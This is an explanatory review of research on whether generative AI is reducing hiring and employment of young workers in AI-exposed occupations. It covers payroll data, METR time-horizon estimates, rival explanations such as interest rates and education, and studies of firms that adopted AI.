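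*Generative AI in Action* describes a later field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI helped agents identify problems sooner and finish chats faster. Customers gave higher ratings, but the researchers did not detect a fall in the number who had to try again. They also found signs that the AI disrupted the work of top performers. If AI helps beginners and hinders the best agents, an employer has less reason to pay extra for experience.

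Employers may still hire fewer beginners. Suppose a hypothetical call center has 100 agents, 40 of whom leave and are replaced each year. If everybody becomes 14% more productive and the number of calls stays the same, the center needs only 88 agents. It can reach that number in a year without dismissing anybody by hiring 28 people instead of 40. If the assistant also makes the work more pleasant and only 35 people leave, the center hires 23. The beginners who are hired do better than before, but there are far fewer places for them that year. Most of the drop is temporary, because at the old rate of departures a center with 88 agents would hire about 35 people a year.

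The AI assistant in the study also worked alongside a person. A system that handled the whole conversation would replace both new and experienced workers.

### Which part of the job AI takes

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) helps explain why AI could open some occupations to beginners and close others. It argues that the effect of automation depends on whether it removes the harder or the easier part of a job. If the harder part goes, more people can do what is left, so employment rises and wages fall compared with other occupations. If the easier part goes, the remaining work demands more skill, so wages rise but fewer people qualify.

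Their main example is how computers changed the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks between 1980 and 2018. Both did many routine tasks. For accounting clerks, these were mostly the easier part of the job, and the harder work of solving problems in the accounts remained. For inventory clerks, the routine tasks included pricing and checking records, which were harder than the counting and stocking that remained.

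| | Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Typical hourly pay after inflation, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. By their reasoning, the support agents resemble inventory clerks. The assistant supplies part of the skill that used to separate a good agent from a new one, so a company could hire less experienced people, probably for less money. For junior lawyers, by contrast, AI does the document review and leaves the judgment, which they don't have yet. Davis argues that within one occupation, work that relies on textbook knowledge is the most expert part of a beginner's job but the least expert part of a veteran's.

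If this is right, junior hiring should fall in some exposed occupations and rise in others. An exposure score doesn't distinguish between them, because two jobs may both score 0.6 even if AI can do the hard part of one and the easy part of the other.

The theory is limited by Autor and Thompson's assumptions that each worker has to do all the tasks that remain in a job, and that demand for an occupation's work grows strongly when that work gets cheaper. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because employers didn't want much more bookkeeping. Their evidence also comes from earlier computers, which left people something to do in both occupations.

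### How fast AI is catching up

Hinton's figure of seven months for each doubling in task length matches a March 2025 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and calculates each model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days, or slightly under seven months.

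Hinton's figures were already out of date when he gave his CNN interview in late December 2025. He spoke of coding projects of about an hour, but METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised that estimate to 320 minutes, with a plausible range from under three hours to more than twelve. It used a larger set of 228 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Going from 320 minutes to a working month of 170 hours would take five more doublings, which means almost three years at the old pace and less than two at the newer one.

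Progress continued during the year:

- Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports. The range was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly.
- In May, METR warned in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.
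- On 20 November, METR published an update with longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites the technology news site The Information.

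The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single estimate of a horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons more than twice as long or less than half as long. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

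The professionals who do the tasks in METR's tests have about five years' experience on average, but they have never seen the project before. METR therefore compares its time horizons to the work of a new hire or freelancer, and says that someone who knows the project could do much more in the same time. This gives some support to the second and fifth premises of the juniors-first argument, because the tests compare AI with people who lack the project knowledge that a firm's long-serving staff have.

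AI also performs worse in ordinary work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's results. One extrapolation to September 2026 put the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success at 26.7 hours. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal work was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because the longer figure comes from a general index of AI ability, not from METR's tests. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found a gap when the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

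If task length were the main difference between junior and senior work, AI would replace juniors only a short time before seniors. Suppose a junior's typical assignment takes four hours and a senior's takes a month. The senior's assignment is about five and a half doublings longer, so AI would need a little over three years to get from one to the other at Hinton's pace, and about a year and a half at the latest pace. Seniors have longer than that if judgment is what protects them. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

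## Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs

If AI replaces junior workers before senior ones, employment should fall among the youngest people in exposed occupations while their older colleagues keep their jobs. Most surveys include too few young people in each occupation to show this reliably, so Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), of Stanford University, used payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the call-center study. The paper found that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

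### The payroll records

The records come from ADP, which runs the payroll for American firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so employment can't seem to rise or fall just because ADP gained or lost a customer. They excluded part-time workers and anyone aged 70 or over, which left 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) counted 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25. By comparison, the government's monthly Current Population Survey covers only 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

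ADP assigns each of its roughly 7,000 job titles to an official occupation. About 30% of workers have no title in the data. For the latest version, the researchers filled in many of the missing titles from the same workers' records in other months, which made the results somewhat stronger. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 12% below its November 2022 level with the added titles and 8% below without them.

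The researchers then sorted the occupations into five groups by their 2023 exposure scores, using the version of the score that gives half weight to tasks needing extra software.

| Exposure group | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | Housekeepers, plumbers, home health aides |
| 2 | Nursing assistants, cashiers, electricians |
| 3 | Registered nurses, retail salespeople, truck drivers |
| 4 | Marketing and sales managers |
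| 5 (most exposed) | Software developers, information systems managers |

They also divided workers into six age bands, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and measured changes in employment from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

### The figures of 13%, 16% and 19%

The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, from August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline in employment for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. The November 2025 version raised the figure to 16%, which was still current when *Fortune* ran its article on Hinton in January 2026.

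Actual employment had fallen by much less. According to the November version, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 6% since late 2022, while the number of older workers in them had risen 6% to 9%. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, and employment of young customer service agents had also dropped considerably. Young nursing and home health aides were doing better than older ones.

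The researchers used a different measure for the 19% figure of August 2026 than for the earlier 13% and 16%, so the three headline figures do not by themselves show a steady climb. The 13% and 16% come from a statistical model that compares exposure groups within the same firm. If a bank cuts every kind of job because profits are down, the estimate does not change, since the cut affects all the groups alike. The 19% comes from directly comparing employment growth in the two most exposed groups with growth in the other three, without a model.

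| Version | Data through | Older measure (within firms) | Newer measure (employment gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | 15% (calculated later) |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Not reported |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | No longer the headline | 19% |

The gap grew by four percentage points in eleven months on the newer measure. But when the researchers used their improved data to repeat the August 2025 calculation, which relied on the older measure, the decline in the most exposed group was only about 5% and no longer statistically significant.

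### What the 19% means

Suppose that in November 2022 there were 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs and 1,000 in less exposed jobs. The first group then shrank by about 11%, to 890, and the second grew by about 10%, to 1,100. If the exposed group had grown at the same rate as the other, it would also have reached 1,100, so it is 19% short (890 / 1,100 = 0.81). Roughly half of that shortfall is jobs lost since 2022, and the rest is jobs that growth would have added.

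The gap can also overstate how many young people are without work. For example, if each group would have stayed at 1,000, but 100 people become electricians and nursing assistants instead of programmers or bookkeepers, the exposed group falls to 900 and the other rises to 1,100. The gap is then 18%, although everybody has a job. Payroll records can't show what a new graduate would have done otherwise, so we don't know how much of the real gap comes from such changes of plan.

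Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2%. In November 2022, about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of jobs. An 11% fall in those groups reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%, and growth in other jobs added back about 4%. Employment grew in every older age band, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40, but these job counts also depend on how many people of each age there are.

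Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary for general readers, reports as the first of its six main findings that the data show no economy-wide job losses caused by AI.

The contrast between age bands is much clearer. The next table shows how far employment growth in the most exposed group lagged growth in the least exposed group between November 2022 and June 2026. The data come from a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018.

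| Age | Difference in employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 |

Only the first of these differences is statistically significant. In the main set of firms, workers aged 26 to 30 also fell behind by a statistically significant 7.4 points.

This fits much better with the claim that junior workers lose the most than with the claim that routine work goes first. If AI were replacing everyone who did a certain kind of work, 45-year-olds in exposed occupations should be losing work too. However, the exposure groups don't cleanly test the claim about routine work, because many exposed jobs are not routine.

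The decline in employment may be spreading to slightly older workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reports figures from a dashboard that the Stanford researchers and ADP update every month. In the year to April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 3.8% in highly exposed jobs and rose by 2% in the least exposed jobs. Employment of 31- to 34-year-olds, apparently in the same highly exposed jobs, fell by 1.7%. Employment of 35- to 40-year-olds rose by 2%.

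### Fewer hires

Employment can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. The researchers counted a hire whenever a worker appeared at a firm where they hadn't been the month before, and a separation whenever a worker disappeared from a firm. They divided each twelve-month total by the number of workers at the start.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for all ages and at all levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, whereas they would have fallen less if firms were dismissing exposed juniors. The difference came from hiring, where a gap between more and less exposed young workers opened after 2022. This supports the fourth premise of the juniors-first argument, that firms shrink by not hiring. The researchers mention a possible exception, a study of California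 unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues (2026) that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

The 11% drop therefore comes from comparing two mostly different groups of young people, and doesn't mean that 11% of one group lost their jobs. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026. The people who replaced them in that age range were a few years younger and reached it when firms were hiring fewer beginners for these jobs.

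### Pay and the kind of AI use

Growth in base pay since 2022 differed little by age or AI exposure, even though employment had diverged by about 20 percentage points. The researchers checked that this wasn't just because the average included fewer low-paid beginners, as could have happened in the Dallas wage data. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Among young people starting a new job, pay had no clear relationship with exposure.

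One possible explanation is that employers are slow to change pay and adjust hiring first. Another is that the two opposite effects on wages in Autor and Thompson's theory are canceling each other out. The data also leave out bonuses, shares and overtime, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs.

The type of AI use seems to matter more than the amount. Using Anthropic's records of what people do with Claude, the researchers separated use that automates work from use that complements it. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use. The difference was 3.6 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Newer usage data, from September 2025 to April 2026, showed a similar gap of about 8 points for the youngest group.

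The evidence that complementary use protects jobs is weaker. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment growth was about 2.4 points higher for each additional standard deviation of complementary use. For the youngest workers, the estimate was slightly positive with the older usage data and slightly negative with the newer data, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Claude had sorted the conversations into the two types, and its users didn't necessarily work at firms in the payroll sample.

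The researchers also tested the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge by having an AI model rate all 7,514 job titles for how much of each the job requires. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. But occupations that need codified knowledge also tend to need degrees, and only the pattern for older workers was still significant once the researchers took education into account.

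Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell in every region of the United States, by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. The declines were largest in states where people use Claude most. Average declines were also steeper for young women than for young men, because women more often work in exposed occupations that are shrinking.

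### How well ADP represents the country

Compared with the economy as a whole, the sample of ADP customers has a larger share of manufacturers and wholesalers, a smaller share of shops, hotels and restaurants, and very few firms with fewer than ten employees. It also has a higher share of workers in exposed occupations than national surveys do. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 3.1% nationally, perhaps because firms that survive for more than five years tend to be growing.

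The main sample excludes startups founded after January 2021, so if a young programmer joins one instead of a large company, the sample has one fewer job even though the programmer is employed. The researchers got similar results when they allowed firms to enter and leave the sample, but ADP's data would still miss many small new businesses.

The researchers used the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, to check whether the pattern holds nationally. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds between 2022 and 2024, the latest year the survey covered. A negative number means the most exposed group grew more slowly than the least exposed group. The survey column includes only full-time employees, to match the ADP data.

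| Sector | ADP, in percentage points | National survey, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| Goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources give very similar results for professional services, information and finance. For the whole economy, the survey gap is so small that it could be zero. One reason is that these three sectors employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP sample but only about 21% of those in the survey.

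The biggest disagreement is over education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment rising by about 13% in the most exposed occupations and falling by about 12% in the least exposed. Some of this difference is probably an artifact of a recent change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration. The change altered the weights given to different respondents, and the Bureau advises against comparing totals across years. Counting respondents without weights reduces the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 24.5 to 11.2 percentage points. We can't draw conclusions about healthcare alone from these figures because the sector also includes teachers and government officials.

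Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the pattern's direction is consistent with national data but its size may be specific to their sample. They warn against applying the 19% figure to the whole economy.

### US government records

Some of the best support for the payroll study comes from *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Tucker used government records that link employees to their employers to compare 22- to 24-year-olds across industries with different exposure to AI within each state. Comparing industries is less precise than comparing occupations, because a receptionist and a programmer at the same software company count as equally exposed.

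In the most exposed fifth of these state industries, hiring of young people dropped soon after ChatGPT came out. Over the next ten quarters, young people's employment there fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, mainly because of the drop in hiring. It was stable in less exposed industries. Tucker found the same association in most sectors, so technology companies alone don't explain it. Earnings growth for young workers slowed only slightly in the most exposed industries, which is consistent with the Stanford finding on pay.

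By early 2025, the hiring rate had largely recovered, but mainly because employment had shrunk. Similarly, once the hypothetical call center in the previous section has shrunk, it again replaces the usual share of its agents each year but hires fewer people than before. Such a recovery would stop the decline in employment without reversing it. In the ADP data, however, the gap was still growing in mid-2026.

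### Evidence from other countries

In France, too, permanent hires of young people fell more after the end of 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work, according to Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, the country's central bank (8 October 2026). They also found that fewer permanent contracts were ending, and that firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in their total number of employees.

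French newspapers and websites preferred larger-sounding numbers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people in its headline, and gave their ages as 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) cited a 28% fall in junior hires in office occupations. Both figures are falls in hiring, which can be much larger than falls in employment. Firms hire less when fewer people leave, and some young people may have found temporary work instead.

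According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report likewise says that AI has affected the labor market mainly through hiring and entry, rather than by displacing people who already have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a British study by Klein Teeselink (2025) that found declines in entry-level employment in AI-exposed jobs. In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found minimal effects on entry-level workers' earnings or hours.

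Canadian evidence fits the Stanford results less well. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, January 2026), a Statistics Canada study, used the country's monthly labor force survey. Between November 2022 and December 2025, the number of employees aged 15 to 29 grew by about 5%, compared with 10% for those aged 30 to 49. But young people in jobs that AI might replace did not do significantly worse than those in other jobs. Job vacancies also fell at similar rates in both types of jobs.

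Young Canadians were therefore falling behind whether or not their jobs were exposed to AI. The young population had grown by about 9% since 2022, so a 5% rise in employment left a smaller share of them with jobs. Mehdi and Frenette point to other possible influences, including immigration, the aftermath of the pandemic and trade tensions with the United States.

The Canadian study could have missed a pattern like the American one. Its youngest age band includes both 15-year-olds with weekend jobs and 29-year-olds with several years' experience, and the survey may be too small to detect a moderate difference between groups of young workers. It also uses a different measure of AI exposure, which puts retail salespeople in the same high-risk category as software engineers. When Mehdi and Frenette looked at programmers and similar workers separately, their result was closer to Stanford's. Employment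 in these jobs grew about as fast as in others, but the gains went mostly to people aged 30 to 49, while the number of workers under 30 stagnated.

The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people have found it harder to get work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, while people have left or lost jobs at about the same rate in both. This resembles the American pattern of weak hiring without extra layoffs, but it began before ChatGPT and isn't limited to young workers. Statistics Canada has found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

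## Whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring

AI probably caused part of the decline in junior hiring, but nobody has measured how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and warn against reading them as proof that AI is responsible. Young office workers faced other problems at about the same time: interest rates rose steeply, a pandemic hiring boom ended, many offices switched to remote work, and new graduates had spent part of their education in lockdown.

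### Interest rates and timing

The best-known case against AI as the cause is *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026). Both economists work at Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer. They used 238 million American job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, and found that advertisements for the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates that March.

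Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms put off expanding. About 38% of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing. When firms stop hiring, employment falls only gradually, as people leave and nobody replaces them. A hiring slump that began in the spring of 2022 could therefore show up in payrolls around the time of ChatGPT's release.

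They also doubt that firms could have replaced junior staff so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software developers and customer service agents had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let other companies build ChatGPT into their software only in March of that year, and it did not sell a version with privacy guarantees for businesses until August. In a Census Bureau survey in late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

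The Stanford researchers replied on 9 February 2026 in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used estimates from a 2020 study by Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, and found that AI-exposed jobs are less sensitive on average. Construction work, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. The most exposed young workers also did worse than average both in occupations sensitive to interest rates and in those that are not.

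Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited the same 2020 study for the opposite conclusion, because it found that interest rates have more effect on workers whose tasks are easy to automate. Both readings could be correct, since tasks that were easy to automate before 2020 were presumably mostly routine, and many AI-exposed jobs are not. The study's estimates can't settle the argument, because they come from the years before 2020 and, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues later acknowledged, mainly reflect how interest rates affect goods-producing industries. They also don't distinguish between young and older workers, so they reveal little about how the 2022 rate increases affected a 23-year-old programmer.

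In the Stanford researchers' comparison within firms, the decline among the most exposed young workers became statistically significant only in 2024. They accepted that other causes probably explained at least part of the earlier decline. *What is really happening to jobs*, a July 2026 review from SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, similarly argues that AI is a more plausible cause from 2024 on, because the models had improved a great deal by then and many more firms were using them. The sudden drop in the original graphs just after ChatGPT's release is therefore weak evidence that AI had an effect.

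The latest payroll data make the comparison within firms harder to interpret. The fall in young workers' employment is no longer statistically significant in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but under the same rules about which firms to include, employment in the next most exposed fifth is down by about 12%. With looser rules, the falls are about 7% in the most exposed fifth and 11% in the next, and both are significant. Within firms, young workers' employment has therefore fallen in exposed occupations, but the largest fall is not where exposure scores are highest.

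Problems specific to technology companies explain little of the wider decline in junior hiring. Many of these companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and from 2022 a change in US tax law stopped firms from immediately deducting the full cost of software development. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues got almost the same result when they excluded computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller one when they excluded technology firms.

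### What a hiring freeze does to the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that a general hiring freeze would look as if it targeted young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and each year the oldest retire and 100 new 22-year-olds start. If firms then hire nobody at any level and dismiss nobody for a year, everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22-to-25 group has 300 members instead of 400, a fall of 25%. The 26-to-30 group still has 500, because as many people turn 26 as turn 31, and all the older groups also stay the same size.

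In the imaginary occupation, a hiring freeze shrinks only the youngest group because only beginners enter. In a real one, some experienced workers leave for other fields and firms hire replacements from elsewhere, so a freeze would shrink the older groups too. Still, the youngest group depends most on new hires, so a fall confined to that group doesn't show that firms wanted fewer juniors in particular.

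How long hiring stayed low determines whether the arithmetic can explain a gap that was still growing in 2026. The table extends the example to two cases. In the first, hiring returns to normal after the year-long freeze. In the second, firms never freeze hiring but permanently hire a fifth fewer beginners.

| Years since the change began | Size of the 22-to-25 group after a one-year freeze | Size after a lasting cut of one-fifth |
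|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25% | −5% |
| 2 | −25% | −10% |
| 3 | −25% | −15% |
| 4 | −25% | −20% |
| 5 | Back to normal | −20% |

The employment gap was still growing in the year to June 2026, which a lasting cut in hiring can explain but a brief freeze in 2022 can't. If firms reduced beginner hiring in late 2022 and kept it at the lower level, the youngest group would keep shrinking until late 2026, even without further cuts.

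Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. This is good evidence against a temporary shock, and interest rates are unlikely to have been a lasting shock because they later fell. But the widening isn't evidence that the cause, whatever it is, was getting stronger, though continued widening well into 2027 would be.

Exposed jobs may also depend more on new hires at these ages, because more of them require a degree, so people start them at 22 or later. A general slowdown in hiring would then affect exposed jobs more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by looking at jobs that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, for whom exposed and less exposed jobs are more alike in how much they depend on new hires. They found a similar gap in both cases, although the figures for the younger group are volatile because the sample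 is small.

Job advertisements are a more direct test. If firms were replacing juniors with AI, advertisements for junior jobs should have fallen further than those for senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, the two fell roughly in parallel from the spring of 2022, and junior advertisements stabilized sooner. This is probably their best evidence against AI as the main cause, at least up to August 2025.

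However, job advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring. Early in the pandemic, advertisements fell more for exposed jobs than for other jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet take this as a sign that exposed jobs are sensitive to any economic shock. But in the payroll records, hiring fell less for exposed jobs than for other jobs during the pandemic.

### Education

Education poses the most serious statistical challenge to the Stanford result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in each of 608 occupations between November 2022 and June 2026. They then estimated how much that change differed between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, first without adjustment and then holding other occupational characteristics constant. An estimate of −0.18 means that employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth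 than in the least exposed. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Held constant | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.18 | −0.25 to −0.11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.18 | −0.26 to −0.10 |
| Remote work | −0.15 | −0.24 to −0.06 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −0.09 | −0.20 to +0.01 |
| All three | −0.08 | −0.19 to +0.03 |

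Controlling for college degrees halves the estimate, and with all three controls it is no longer statistically significant. In the sample of firms with records only since 2021, controlling for the college share alone shrinks the estimate even more, from −0.19 to −0.06.

The interpretation depends on why education matters. It could be a confounder, something that is correlated with AI exposure and separately affects hiring. For example, if remote teaching during the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, firms might hire fewer of them whether or not AI could do the work. Part of the −0.18 estimate would then be due to schooling rather than AI, and −0.09 would be closer to AI's actual effect.

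But AI could also be the reason firms hire fewer graduates, because it can supply the same codified knowledge. In that case, comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure, and −0.18 is the better estimate. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

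The range of −0.19 to +0.03 in the last row of the table is also very wide. It includes both zero and the whole of the original estimate. It is this wide mainly because exposure and education are so strongly correlated. No more than 35% of workers have a degree in any of the least exposed occupations, so few pairs of occupations differ in exposure but not in education.

Looking at occupations with few graduates avoids some of this problem. Where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed, and the same split appeared among workers up to age 30. Worse schooling for graduates can hardly explain that split. Where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and AI exposure made much less difference. Young graduates in general were doing worse for some reason that the exposure scores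 don't capture well.

### Remote work

Remote work could make firms less willing to hire beginners, who learn less away from experienced colleagues. Many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

Researchers using different data have reached opposite conclusions about whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and reduced junior hiring. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link became much weaker after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson's team repeated the analysis with payroll data, measuring the share of new hires who were young. Between 2019 and 2025, this share fell by about 1.1 percentage points more for each additional standard deviation of AI exposure. After they accounted for remote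 work, the figure rose to 1.5 points, and remote work itself was no longer associated with less junior hiring.

The disagreement may come from the data or from how each team defined junior workers. Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the position, and the Stanford researchers used age. The payroll estimates also vary for reasons unrelated to generative AI. The same measure changed by about 0.4 points between 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT.

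Even among jobs that people can't easily do from home, young people's employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, so remote work can't be the whole explanation. These jobs include some with fairly high AI exposure, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist.

The decline is also international. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that the junior share of new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia was 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. This makes a purely American cause, such as the change in tax law, less likely. It doesn't help distinguish between AI, remote work and interest rates as causes, because all three affected all four countries.

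### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Jobs exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, when many of the people in them could keep working while restaurants and shops closed. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. This relative employment then fell by about 30 points, returning to roughly its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and eventually dropping about 17 points below it.

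Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if exposed jobs had only been returning to normal, the fall should have stopped in late 2022. That seems right, but the speed of the fall is harder to reconcile with a large effect of ChatGPT. Exposed jobs lost 13 points in roughly two and a half years before its release and 17 in the three and a half years after, which is about five points a year in both periods. This rough calculation uses only the start and end of each period, so it could miss a pause or a change of pace. The similar rates suggest that a new cause took over as the pandemic effect ended, or that an older cause persisted throughout. Frank and colleagues also found that AI-exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT.

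The declines among young workers are largest where people use Claude to automate tasks. This supports the possibility that AI caused them, because there is no obvious reason why interest rates, schooling or remote work would produce that pattern.

### American firms that adopted AI

All of this evidence compares occupations by what AI could do in them. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is more direct. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) does this using LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the firms in the data but about 16% of the jobs.

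Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at the adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no similar change. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, and it fell more in occupations exposed to AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm at the same time, which controls for anything that affects the whole firm, and again found a drop of roughly 9%. In another test, they aligned firms by the date of each firm's first such advertisement. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was 8% lower after eight quarters, with no significant difference beforehand.

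They also tested whether interest rates could explain the decline, by checking how employment at these firms had responded to unexpected central bank decisions. Junior employment responded no differently at adopters than at other firms. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs. This is some of the best evidence that AI was a cause, because it's hard to see why higher interest rates would remove those particular tasks.

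The design can't rule out that the same decision led to both changes. New managers who want to cut costs might hire an AI specialist and stop recruiting graduates in the same quarter, and comparing earlier trends would not reveal this.

The decline also started surprisingly early, when AI could do much less than it can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over soon. This would explain the timing, since a firm can stop hiring long before its new software works. It would also mean that hiring could recover if firms had expected too much of AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger had no data to test this idea directly.

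### Danish workplaces

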